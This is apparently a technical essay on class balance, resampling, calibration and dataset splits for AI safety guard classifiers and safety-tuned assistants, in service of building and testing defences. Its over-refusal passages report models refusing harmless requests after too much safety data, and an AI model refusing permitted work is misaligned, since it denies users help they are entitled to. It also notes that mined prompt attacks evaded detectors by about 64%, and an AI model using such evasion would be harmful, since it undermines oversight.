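If 1% of messages are harmful, a guard model that lets everything through is right 99% of the time but catches no harmful messages. On a test set with equal classes, it is right only 50% of the time, which makes the failure obvious. Balance also helps during training, because models learn from small batches of records. If 1% of records are harmful, about 72% of 32-record batches contain no harmful records, while with equal classes the average batch contains 16.

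To balance the classes by deletion, the developer in the running example throws away 1,500 harmless records. Each harmless record has a 30% chance of deletion, so a kind of request with only two examples has about a 9% chance of disappearing. A less obvious problem is that the model learns from the balanced data that half of all inputs are harmful, and its scores reflect that.

### What a score means in use

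Many guard models give a score between 0 and 1 along with the label. A score of 0.9 should mean that 90% of such texts are harmful, but the model can only learn this for the mix of texts in its training data. Bayes' rule shows how to convert the score for a different mix:

odds of harm for text x = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)] × prior odds

The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, and the prior odds are the number of harmful inputs per harmless input. The fraction in brackets is how many times as common the text is among harmful inputs as among harmless ones. If this fraction is the same in training and in use, it cancels when we divide the equation for use by the equation for training. The result is the prior-shift correction:

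deployed odds = model odds × (deployed prior odds ÷ training prior odds)

A score of 0.9 means the odds that a message is harmful are 9 to 1. The developer trained the guard on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples (prior odds of 1), but in use it will receive one harmful message for every 99 harmless ones. The odds for the same score in use are therefore 9 × 1/99, or 0.091, which is a probability of about 8%.

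| Score after training at 1:1 | Probability of harm at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

The developer must set the threshold at 0.99 instead of 0.5 to flag only messages that are more likely harmful than not. The correction changes every score but not the order of the messages, so it can't fix a model that confuses phishing requests with fraud warnings.

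The base rate also affects how many of a guard's alarms are false. Suppose a guard catches 95% of harmful messages. The table shows its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, at two false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Precision on a balanced test set | Precision at a 1% base rate | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 66% | 16% |

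If 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, both guards catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones. The guard with the higher false-positive rate raises 495 false alarms, while the other raises about 50. On a balanced test set, the two guards look almost equally good.

Telling them apart requires a lot of harmless text, because a small sample contains few false positives. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 real conversations and reported a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, which corresponds to only 19 conversations.

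### When the content of a class changes

The prior-shift correction assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use, and that only the proportions of the classes differ. Random deletion within a class satisfies this assumption on average, but rule filters usually don't, because they delete some kinds of text more often than others.

Let a(x, y) again be the chance that a record with text x and label y survives the filters, and ā(y) the average for its class. After filtering, the fraction in Bayes' rule is too large by a factor of

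[a(x, harmful) / ā(harmful)] ÷ [a(x, harmless) / ā(harmless)]

The earlier rule kept 90% of the harmful records with a certain phrase and 10% of the harmless ones, although the phrase was equally common in both classes. If nearly all other records survive, the factor is about 9. A model trained at 1:1 that judges messages by this phrase alone gives those containing it a score of 0.9. The correction lowers this to 8.3%, but the true probability is 1%, and class weights can't remove the error.

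Weighting each category separately can repair more, but it corrects only the proportions. The developer in the running example could restore fraud to a tenth of the harmful class by giving each of the 90 remaining records 4.2 times its normal weight. But if a refusal filter had deleted every loan scam that contained the word "legal", the 90 records would include no scams of this kind, and extra weight on the others couldn't replace them.

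Some developers deliberately change what a class contains. In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) repeatedly generate prompt attacks, select those that a detector misses and add them to its training data. The mined attacks reduced baseline detectors' detection of malicious prompts by about 64%. Retraining on the missed attacks then improved detectors in fewer rounds than the baseline strategies did. Adding such attacks can be a good use of training data, but it makes the harmful class more evasive than ordinary traffic, so the prior-shift correction no longer holds exactly. Chen and colleagues sensibly keep a separate test set with no generated or selected attacks.

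### Resampling, loss weights and thresholds

Developers can change the class balance by undersampling, which deletes records from the larger class, or oversampling, which copies records from the smaller one. Loss weighting keeps one copy of every record but multiplies its contribution to the training loss. They can also leave the data unchanged and adjust the threshold above which the model flags a text.

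For an ideal model, these methods are interchangeable. Counting every harmful record k times multiplies the model's odds that a text is harmful by k, for every text. Flagging texts with odds above 1 then gives the same decisions as training on the original data and flagging texts with odds above 1/k.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a method that creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones. In one study it covers, undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class. The resampled models ranked cases no better than models trained on the original data. Changing the decision threshold improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms as much as resampling did.

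In a project with 1,566 clinical prediction models, random oversampling and undersampling generally made the models overestimate risk without ranking cases any better. Developers of new resampling methods could easily overlook this harm. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review's collection measured calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

*Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-evaluates published clinical prediction tasks, advises against routine rebalancing when the goal is reliable probabilities. It also warns that oversampling can make a model overfit repeated cases and that SMOTE can create unrealistic patients.

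*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared the methods on five public datasets with two kinds of decision-tree model. The table shows average results. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and AUC measures how well a model ranks cases.

| Method | Calibration error | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
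| Loss weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |

Undersampling has the best F1 and by far the worst calibration, so a developer who looked only at F1 would choose it. Much of its calibration error comes from one dataset with 34 positive cases, where undersampling left about 50 training records and raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. On the other four datasets, it roughly doubled the average error, from 0.063 to 0.134.

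Loss weights did little damage here, but this may not hold for guard models. The experiment's random forests grow each tree until its leaves are nearly pure, and a leaf with only one class predicts the same probability whatever the weights are. Weights may shift a language model's scores more.

The recalibration in the last row is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed frequencies on held-out data. Liu also tried the prior-shift correction, which needs no extra data. This correction didn't fix gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE, whose calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096, but a flexible recalibration curve fitted to held-out data lowered the error to 0.026. Liu attributes the failure to interpolated cases changing what the rare class looks like, though the paper doesn't test this formally.

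If so, the problem is probably worse for synthetic safety data, because SMOTE mixes real cases while a generator may write an entire class. A developer therefore can't rely on the prior-shift correction alone and needs labelled messages from real traffic to check what the scores mean.

All these studies use tables of numbers or clinical records, and resampling only rearranges existing cases. Generated harmful requests can add information that the original data lacks, so the studies don't show that developers should generate fewer of them. They do give a reason not to delete harmless records just to equalise the totals. The developer in the running example could get the same class balance without deleting any records by giving each of the 5,000 harmless ones a weight of 0.7.

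Full recalibration requires many real messages when harm is rare, because 10,000 messages at a 1% base rate contain only about 100 harmful ones. Setting a threshold to limit false positives is easier because it mainly requires harmless traffic. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and chose the one that caught the most test jailbreaks within fixed limits. One limit was that the full system could flag at most 0.5 percentage points more of the multi-turn WildChat conversations than a system without classifiers did. Choosing a threshold this way offsets most of the training ratio's effect on the scores.

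### The ratios that guard developers choose

Published training sets range from equal classes to a clear majority of harmless examples. Shaheer and colleagues made their prompt-injection set half malicious and half benign. The table compares this set with two larger projects.

| Training set | Harmful | Harmless | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaheer and colleagues' injection set | 50% | 50% | – |
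| DT-Guard | 39.1% | 55.4% | 5.5% |
| HaloGuard | 35.0% | 65.0% | – |

Balancing DT-Guard's data reduced it from 1,121,574 records to 811,897. Liu and colleagues chose the ratio to include enough unsafe examples to learn from, enough safe ones to limit over-refusal, and some borderline ones for ambiguous cases. These goals are reasonable, but they don't establish 55 to 39 as the best ratio. The team compares versions of DT-Guard that differ in their labels and training methods, so the comparison doesn't test the ratio.

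*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that doubling the number of safe examples, starting from equal classes, made a guard more permissive, and some borderline test examples changed from unsafe to safe. The prior-shift correction predicts which ones should change. Doubling the safe examples halves the odds of harm, so a text changes label if its original odds were between 1 and 2, equivalent to a score between 0.5 and 0.67.

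The team used this effect to find contested cases. It split the training data into two halves and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team labelled a text "controversial" if the pair disagreed. This is cheaper than asking people to find ambiguous cases, but it selects texts near the boundary the models have learned, so it finds the wrong cases if the original labels put that boundary in the wrong place.

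The report first says that extra safe examples make a guard permissive, but then says that the strict model, which tends to predict "unsafe", received extra safe examples and the loose model received extra unsafe ones. The descriptions of the two models are probably swapped, since the first finding agrees with the theory. The mistake doesn't affect the controversial label, which depends only on whether the two models disagree.

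A user of Qwen3Guard can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The better choice depends on the test set. With the 4-billion-parameter model, strict mode has the higher F1 on the Aegis test set (90.8 versus 76.3), but loose mode has the higher F1 on ToxicChat (82.8 versus 69.5). No single ratio or threshold would be best for both test sets, because the people who labelled them used different standards for what counts as harmful.

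This also affects comparisons between guards. *HaloGuard 1.0* compares its models with Qwen3Guard in strict mode throughout, which gives Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version an average F1 of 86.2. Choosing the better mode for each test raises that to 90.0, close to the smaller HaloGuard model's 90.9. That choice requires knowing the test results, so 90.0 overstates Qwen3Guard's performance, but much of the gap seems to come from where each guard sets the boundary between harmful and harmless.

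### What happened when HaloGuard added translations

HaloGuard's developers found that too much harmless text can weaken detection. When they first merged 46 languages into the dataset, translated harmless records grew to 65.6% of the pool, and the guard caught fewer harmful prompts on English benchmarks. The prior-shift correction would predict this, because a lower harmful share lowers every score. But the merge also diluted the English data, and the paper gives no recall figures that could separate the two effects.

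The developers then limited each language other than English to eight records per subcategory and kept all the original English records. The finished set is 44.7% translated harmless text, 18.0% translated harmful text and 37.3% English text.

The paper's account of the first merge is inconsistent. The text compares a harmful share of 24.9% with 42.8% for English, but the table gives 42.8% as English's share of the whole pool, so we can't tell how far the harmful share fell.

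The paper also says that each language has roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless records, but in its table the harmful share ranges from 25.4% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean to 45.4% in English.

### What the harmless class contains

Two guards trained on equally large harmless classes can behave very differently. Sharma and colleagues tested this by training their chemical-weapons classifiers with and without generated harmless data, keeping a fixed pool of other harmless conversations in both versions. Including the generated data improved robustness, the share of jailbreaks caught within the limit on false positives, by over 40%.

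Training on harmless examples can help a classifier catch attacks by letting the developer lower the threshold. Suppose some harmless chemistry questions score 0.95, and the developer has to set the threshold above that to stay within the limit on false positives. An attack that scores 0.9 then gets through. If better training data lowers the scores of the chemistry questions to 0.6, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.8 and catch the attack.

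The team also removed three parts of the harmless data, one at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, such as phishing, which these classifiers are meant to allow. Removing any of them reduced performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single part mattered most for both classifiers. Ordinary conversation alone doesn't seem to teach a classifier the limits of its policy.

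An imbalance can also arise when a developer adds only attacks. Sharma and colleagues' automated red teaming produced only harmful examples, and training on every successful attack made the classifiers refuse too much. The team removed attacks that didn't really get the harmful question answered and added a roughly equal number of harmless questions on harmful subjects, such as how civilians can protect themselves against chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together usually made up less than 2% of the training data, so a small, one-sided addition may be enough to shift a classifier.

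*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds of false positive that require different harmless data:

- Boundary false positives are harmless requests close to a forbidden one, such as a question about defending against malware. HaloGuard's training set has 602,769 harmless records written for such boundaries, including the harmless halves of its pairs.
- Baseline false positives are ordinary messages that a guard flags because of something unrelated to harm, such as an aggressive tone or unusual formatting. Another 216,137 records cover everyday subjects such as cooking, programming and news.

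A guard model needs different kinds of harmless examples in its training data. Adding cooking questions won't train it to allow a harmless question about malware, nor will adding more malware questions stop it from flagging an angry complaint about a late delivery. HaloGuard's developers steer even many of its general records towards wording that resembles harmful requests, so the guard may still get too little ordinary text in training.

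The general records are also spread unevenly across languages. They make up 7.9% of the English data and 28.7% of the mainly European group, which has the lowest false positive rate in the multilingual test (16.2%, against 22.1% for English). This fits the idea that general text prevents baseline false positives, but other groups don't follow the pattern. General records make up about 21% of the data for both the Southeast Asian languages and the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group, yet the false positive rate is 62.7% for the former and 22.5% for the latter.

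The mix of harmless messages a guard sees in use also matters, because its false positive rate is much higher for some users, such as chemistry teachers, than for most. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry-related WildChat conversations beyond those the protected model refused itself, about nine times the increase they found in ordinary traffic.

### How much safety data an assistant needs

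A guard's developer can change its threshold after training, but an assistant writes an answer or a refusal directly, with no threshold to adjust. The share of safety examples in an assistant's training data therefore has a more lasting effect on how readily it refuses.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gave an early estimate of the right share of safety examples in fine-tuning data. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the data, made LLaMA models much safer. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

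In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of shares of harmful prompts at an earlier stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning. They had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters write reasoning and answers for harmful and ordinary prompts, then trained it on its own output. They varied the share of harmful prompts from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points and kept the total amount of data the same.

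When the training data contained no harmful prompts, 47% of attacks on the model succeeded. When it contained only harmful prompts, no attacks succeeded, but the model refused 88% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, and its average score on general tasks fell to 45%. One would expect this from a model that had seen only harmful requests and safe ways to turn them down.

A share of 25% gave the best balance. It was the only share that kept attack success below 9%, over-refusal below 10% and the average score on general tasks above 81%. But the experiment used one model size and tested shares that were far apart, so the best share could just as well be 15% or 35%. This result is for training on about 200 million tokens before fine-tuning, so it doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 3%.

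Later fine-tuning can change the result again. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 10,000 examples, varying the share of safety data. The table shows the attack success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Model and source of the fine-tuning answers | No safety examples | Half safety examples | Only safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, own answers | 13.6% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
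| Base model, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers | 29.1% | 22.8% | 26.8% |
| Safety mid-trained model, own answers | 7.6% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

In this table, the source of the answers matters more than the share of safety examples. With Claude's answers, the model was less safe after training on safety examples alone than after training on an equal mix. The share mattered far more for a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, where attack success with Claude's answers fell from 37.3% without safety examples to 8.0% with only safety examples.

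Adding more safety data hardly reduced general ability in these runs. For the base model trained on its own answers, the average score was 59.4% without safety examples and 66.2% with only safety examples. But the tasks were mostly knowledge questions, reasoning problems and general instructions, which would reveal little about how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer who adjusts the share of safety examples needs a separate test for over-refusal.

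### Evening out the harm categories

Without category balancing, a few common harms can dominate the harmful class. Liu and colleagues sample DT-Guard's nine risk categories to limit the largest ones and preserve the rare ones. A simpler method is to set a maximum category size and fill the small categories with generated text.

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) balances the training data for a model that finds sensitive or malicious documents. The original 116,956 records included 50,000 descriptions of software vulnerabilities from one database. Dobrovolskyi limited each of 51 subcategories to 5,000 records and had GPT-4 write more for those with too few. The resulting set had 78,358 records.

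This evened out the subjects but raised the share of ordinary synthetic records from 28% of the dataset to 51%. Since the small categories received most of the additions, a model could learn to associate GPT-4's style with those categories, just as it can learn to associate a source with harm when each class comes from a different source.

The test results can't rule this out. The model reached 93.8% accuracy on 500 documents from public datasets, but these cover only four of the seven main categories. The evaluation relies on synthetic documents for the other three: credentials, financial records and confidential documents. A model that had learned to recognise generated text could do well on those documents and fail on a real bank statement.

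### Whether a rare, severe harm should get equal weight

Suppose one message in 100,000 asks for help with a chemical weapon, and one in 200 is an insult that breaks the rules. The developer divides 3,500 harmful records equally among ten harm categories, including these two. Each category then has 350 records against 3,500 harmless ones, which gives training odds of 0.1. The table applies the prior-shift correction to a score of 0.9 in each of the two categories, ignoring the other categories.

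| Category | Prior odds in training | Prior odds in use | Probability of harm at a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.1 | about 0.005 | 31% |
| Chemical weapons | 0.1 | about 0.00001 | 0.09% |

Only about one in 1,100 messages with this score would really be about making a chemical weapon. That sounds like a reason to ignore them, but it leaves out the cost of a mistake. If p is the probability of harm, flagging a message is worthwhile when

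p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Flagging a request with a 0.09% chance of being harmful is worthwhile if missing a harmful request is more than about 1,100 times as bad as bothering an innocent user. That may well be true for requests for help with a chemical weapon, especially if a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. For an insult, the developer would probably want a much higher probability of harm before flagging. The two categories therefore need different thresholds, even though they have the same number of training records.

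Severity is therefore a good reason for a lower threshold, but the number of examples should depend on how many ways people can make the request and how closely harmless requests resemble it. The natural share is clearly too small, since a training set of 7,000 records would contain no chemical-weapons requests on average, and a threshold can't help if the model has never learned to recognise them. But having 350 examples of insults is not a reason to include 350 chemical-weapons requests.

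Giving the two classes equal weight can make training worse if the developer has few distinct harmful examples. With 20 usable records, each would have to count 17.5 times, and the model could memorise their wording. Generating 330 more avoids exact repetition, but generators often refuse or write a milder version. The added harmful records also need harmless examples on the same subjects, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the subject itself as a sign of harm.

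HaloGuard's developers assign each policy one of four risk tiers and include only a narrow range of harmless boundary examples for the most dangerous subjects. After training, they set a separate threshold for each of the model's 75 labels, so they can accept more false alarms for severe harms. Sharma and colleagues train separate classifiers for chemical weapons, which lets them set the class balance and thresholds without affecting other categories.

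An assistant has no such threshold, so the case for giving it many examples of a severe harm is stronger. The developer then has to pay closer attention to harmless requests on the same subject, because every extra refusal in the training data can teach the assistant to refuse a chemistry student's harmless question.

In either case, the developer needs a separate test for the rare category. Real traffic won't provide one quickly, since a million messages would contain only about ten requests in that category. If the developer generates the test requests with the same model and templates as the training data, the trained model may score well only because it has learned to recognise that generator's version of the harm.

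## Testing whether the bias reached the trained model

The developer in the running example has 7,000 balanced records and could set aside 1,400 of them at random as a test set. These would have the same templates, filters and class ratio as the training records, so a high score would show that the guard has learned what the pipeline produces, including its biases.

Let err(x, y) be the probability that the guard misjudges text x, whose label is y. Then

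error on the test set = Σ p_train(x, y) · err(x, y)

error in use = Σ p_use(x, y) · err(x, y)

If the pipeline never produces a certain kind of text, that text has a p_train of zero and adds nothing to the first sum, however badly the guard handles it.

Suppose a rule deleted every harmless record containing a certain phrase from both the training and test sets, and the guard now flags every message with that phrase. It also flags 0.5% of other harmless messages. If 2% of real harmless messages contain the phrase, the true false positive rate is 2.5%, but the rate measured on the test set is 0.5%. If recall is 95% and 1% of messages are harmful, the developer would expect 66% of the guard's alarms to be correct, but only 28% would be.

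### Splitting by concept

Random splits are also a problem when a dataset contains pairs, variants and translations of the same request, because these can end up in both the training and test data. *HaloGuard 1.0* avoids this by assigning each concept as a whole to training, evaluation or testing. A concept consists of a prompt, its harmless twin, every version with an attack framing or altered formatting, and all their translations.

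Suppose a dataset has four versions of a request to write a phishing email to bank customers (the original, a role-play version, a Spanish translation and a Hindi one) and four matching versions of a request to explain such an email. The developer puts a random 80% of records into the training set. The chance that a test record has at least one of its other three versions in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The guard can then label the Hindi request correctly because it resembles one in the training set, so the test score partly measures memory.

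With a concept split, all eight records could be in the test set. The guard would then have to apply what it learned from other pairs, such as those about malware or fake invoices.

A random split can also make a guard look worse than it is. If only the harmless twin is in the training set, a guard that has memorized the topic as harmless may mislabel the harmful request. Either way, the score doesn't measure how well the guard handles new topics.

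Leaked test data can raise scores considerably. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small code model to detect security flaws and deliberately added part of the test set to its training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11 on three datasets, and the gain grew almost linearly with the share added. These were exact copies, so translations and paraphrases would probably raise scores less.

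Even when the data is split by concept, the test set contains the same pipeline biases as the training set. If the generator puts the word "may" in most harmless twins, it does so in the test twins too. To detect whether the model learned this pattern, the developer needs test data from another source.

### Holding out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much scores fall when the test data comes from a source the classifier has never seen. The study used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests, attempts to extract a password and ordinary text. Two datasets use the same setup, so Fomin merged them for testing, leaving 17.

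The main classifiers are linear probes that read a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin tests them in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation divides all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

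Fomin reports AUC, the share of malicious-benign pairs that the probe ranks correctly (0.5 for random guessing).

| Model supplying the activations | Cross-validation AUC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUC | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

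The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, a small discrepancy. For Llama, the probe ranks 0.4% of pairs in the wrong order under cross-validation and 8.8% on a new test dataset, 22 times as many.

Part of this gap may arise because Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out AUC pools scores from 17 probes, which may use slightly different scales. But performance also falls on individual datasets. The next table compares the Llama probe's accuracy on new prompts from a dataset it trained on with its accuracy when that dataset was held out. The two columns use different prompts, so small differences mean little.

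| Dataset | Dataset included in training | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The false positive rate on Enron, which contains only harmless emails, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Half of the Jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so a model that always gave the same answer would get 50% right.

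The results for a new dataset also depend heavily on the underlying model. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool output, but the smallest Qwen probe detected none. The threshold with the best F1 also varied across datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73, so a threshold that works for known sources may be far from the best one for new traffic.

### Dataset identity as a shortcut

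Cross-validation lets a probe benefit from recognising where a prompt came from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so for these the source alone determines the label. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a model that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active for any one text.

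The average accuracy gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of classes, so datasets with only one class don't explain the whole gap.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies. The first six rows are for Llama and the last is for Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in held-out performance |
|---|---|
| Penalising information that reveals the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
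| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 points |
| Giving small datasets slightly more weight | −0.5 points |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balancing the classes | 0.0 or −0.1 points, depending on the method |
| Switching off 22 suspected shortcut features | +0.7 points |

None of them came close to closing the gap. The original probes already gave the two classes equal weight, so the experiment shows that equal weights aren't enough, but not what would happen without balancing. Reweighting a dataset of attacks doesn't add any examples that aren't attacks.

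Removing the directions that identify the dataset reduced accuracy the most overall, although the change ranged from a 21.4-point rise on one set of email injections to a 34.4-point fall on InjecAgent. Removing equally many random directions had almost no effect, so the removed dataset directions must also have carried information about attacks. A format such as an email or a tool call reveals the source of a prompt, but it can also be part of the attack.

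Fomin removed each dataset in turn and counted a feature as a shortcut if its weight ever fell below half its weight in the full probe. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama were shortcuts, though other reasonable cutoffs give between 7 and 28. Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Switching off all 14 changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information.

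Some of the gap probably comes from attacks in the new dataset that the probe has never seen, rather than from shortcuts. Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. When both sets of direct harmful requests were missing from training, the probe caught 44.6% of those requests, down from 71.1% when only one set was missing at a time. A low held-out score can therefore come from kinds of examples missing from the training data, from shortcuts or from both.

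The datasets mix text written by people, such as the Enron emails, with text written by models, such as much of WildJailbreak. The study therefore measures dataset bias in general and can't show how much worse synthetic data is. A developer can still apply the method to a synthetic pipeline by leaving out the records from one generator or one template family at a time. If all the generators share a template, leaving one out will underestimate the drop in performance in real use, because the held-out records still resemble the training records.

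### Human and generated data for the same money

Generated examples are much cheaper than human ones, so a fair comparison has to take cost into account. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal cost. They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers or summarise posts. Each training record contains a prompt, a better answer and a worse one.

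The researchers estimate that a human-labelled record costs $1.30. A generated one costs about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation, so $1,000 buys 769 human records or about 98,000 generated helpfulness records. They tested budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also a $13,000 budget for human data. They measured the win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts for which a model judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

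Models trained on generated data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. One model's helpfulness win rate dropped from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 budget. Human data had little effect on helpfulness until the $13,000 budget, where it beat the best generated result for two of the three models. In summarisation, human data never matched generated data. Llama's best win rate was 0.72 with generated data and 0.59 with human data.

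Human data varied in quality too. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models less helpful than they were without training. Mixing the sources, with 95% to 99% of the $13,000 going to human data, nearly always gave worse results than using the better source alone.

Filtering removed 51% of the generated conversations, leaving 105,128 of 214,528, and 29% of the summarisation data. The filters cut introductory remarks such as "Certainly!", discarded texts whose length was unusual for the corresponding human dataset, and deleted texts containing any five-word sequence that occurred in more than 5% of documents. This last rule can also remove a topic if the generator tends to introduce it with the same phrase. The researchers didn't compare models trained with and without the filters, so the filters' contribution is unknown.

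Banerjee and colleagues also modelled the generated helpfulness data on the human dataset the test prompts came from. This may have helped, though human data from that dataset did worse than human data from another source.

The results apply only partly to safety. The early plateau probably carries over, because additional text from one generator adds less and less new information. But a win rate averages over ordinary prompts, and a guard can do well on average while missing nearly all loan scams. The study gives little reason to skip human examples of rare harms, where a few hundred records might cover cases that 98,000 generated ones miss.

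### Comparisons on safety data and real traffic

Few studies directly compare human and generated text on safety tasks. The YouthSafe experiment made this comparison by removing each source in turn, but most of its test set was synthetic. Human data isn't necessarily safer. When Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned a small model on human answers to general questions, several of its replies to harmful requests were both harmful and low-quality.

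*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found no significant difference between real and generated text in a test of how language models respond to harmful content. Uncensored models rewrote 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and the test used the 184 rewrites that OpenAI's moderation tool still flagged, along with their originals. The result doesn't apply to text that a generator writes from a role alone, because a rewritten post keeps what a real person said. The experiment also used the posts to test models, not to train them.

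The source of the test queries can change a guard model's results. In *NodeSyn* (2026), one of the guards tested found violations in 0.07% of answers to self-harm queries written by people, 0.19% of answers to ordinary generated queries and 0.56% of answers to queries generated by the paper's own method. That method is designed to make queries riskier, so the differences don't come only from whether a person wrote the queries.

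A test set should also contain real text in both classes. The harmful queries that Lakara and colleagues used for training were all generated, but their test set had real queries in both classes, so their guard couldn't succeed just by telling real queries from generated ones.

ToxicChat is one of the few public test sets drawn from real conversations with a chatbot. The version described in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) has 2,491 safe and 362 harmful examples. Both HaloGuard models score lower on it than on the other six benchmarks they were tested on. The class ratio may be part of the reason. A guard with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.95 on a balanced test set, but 0.83 on ToxicChat, where only 12.7% of examples are harmful. Developers should therefore compare miss rates and false positive rates, because a lower F1 doesn't prove that real conversations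 are harder.

Even ToxicChat isn't an independent test for every guard. Ilin and colleagues used ToxicChat, WildGuard, HarmBench and OpenAI's moderation data for both training and testing, and HaloGuard's generator imitated prompts from the training portions of several benchmarks. Keeping the test records out of training prevents direct leakage, but the guard can still learn each dataset's style and labelling conventions. Leaving the whole source out of training would show how much that familiarity helps.

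### When the benchmark label is wrong

Some apparent failures are errors in the benchmark. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with an English benchmark label. They judged 731 labels to be wrong (51.5%), 648 cases to be real errors by the guard (45.6%) and 41 to be ambiguous (2.9%). They judged the label wrong in 77% of the cases where the guard missed a prompt labelled harmful, but in 3% of the cases where it flagged a prompt labelled harmless.

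Some of the disputed labels do seem wrong. For example, one benchmark marks "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. After the corrections, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its F1 rose from 90.9 to 95.3.

The developers judged these disagreements by their own constitution, which also determined what the guard learned. If the constitution permits something that the benchmark forbids, a guard that has learned the constitution will label it differently from the benchmark, and the developers will count the guard as correct. Their review is a fair test of whether the guard follows the constitution, but it is weaker evidence that the benchmark's labels are wrong by the benchmark's own rules.

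The review also covered only failures, so it could hardly lower the score. Suppose a guard agrees with 950 of 1,000 labels, and a review finds that 25 of the 50 disagreements are label errors. Accuracy rises from 95% to 97.5%. But if 25 of the 950 agreed labels are also wrong, the guard made those mistakes too, and its true accuracy is still 95%. The paper calls its corrected figures a conservative lower bound, but that overlooks possible errors in the agreed labels. It also doesn't correct the scores of competing guards, so the 95.3 can't be compared with theirs.

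Other developers have also questioned benchmark labels that disagree with their own systems. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its guard's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents replies that a benchmark labels safe but its system classifies as unsafe, such as one explaining how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. HaloGuard's reviewers mostly found benchmarks too strict, while CourtGuard's examples suggest that a benchmark was too lenient. Both can be right because the benchmarks differ, but each team found errors that favoured its own system.

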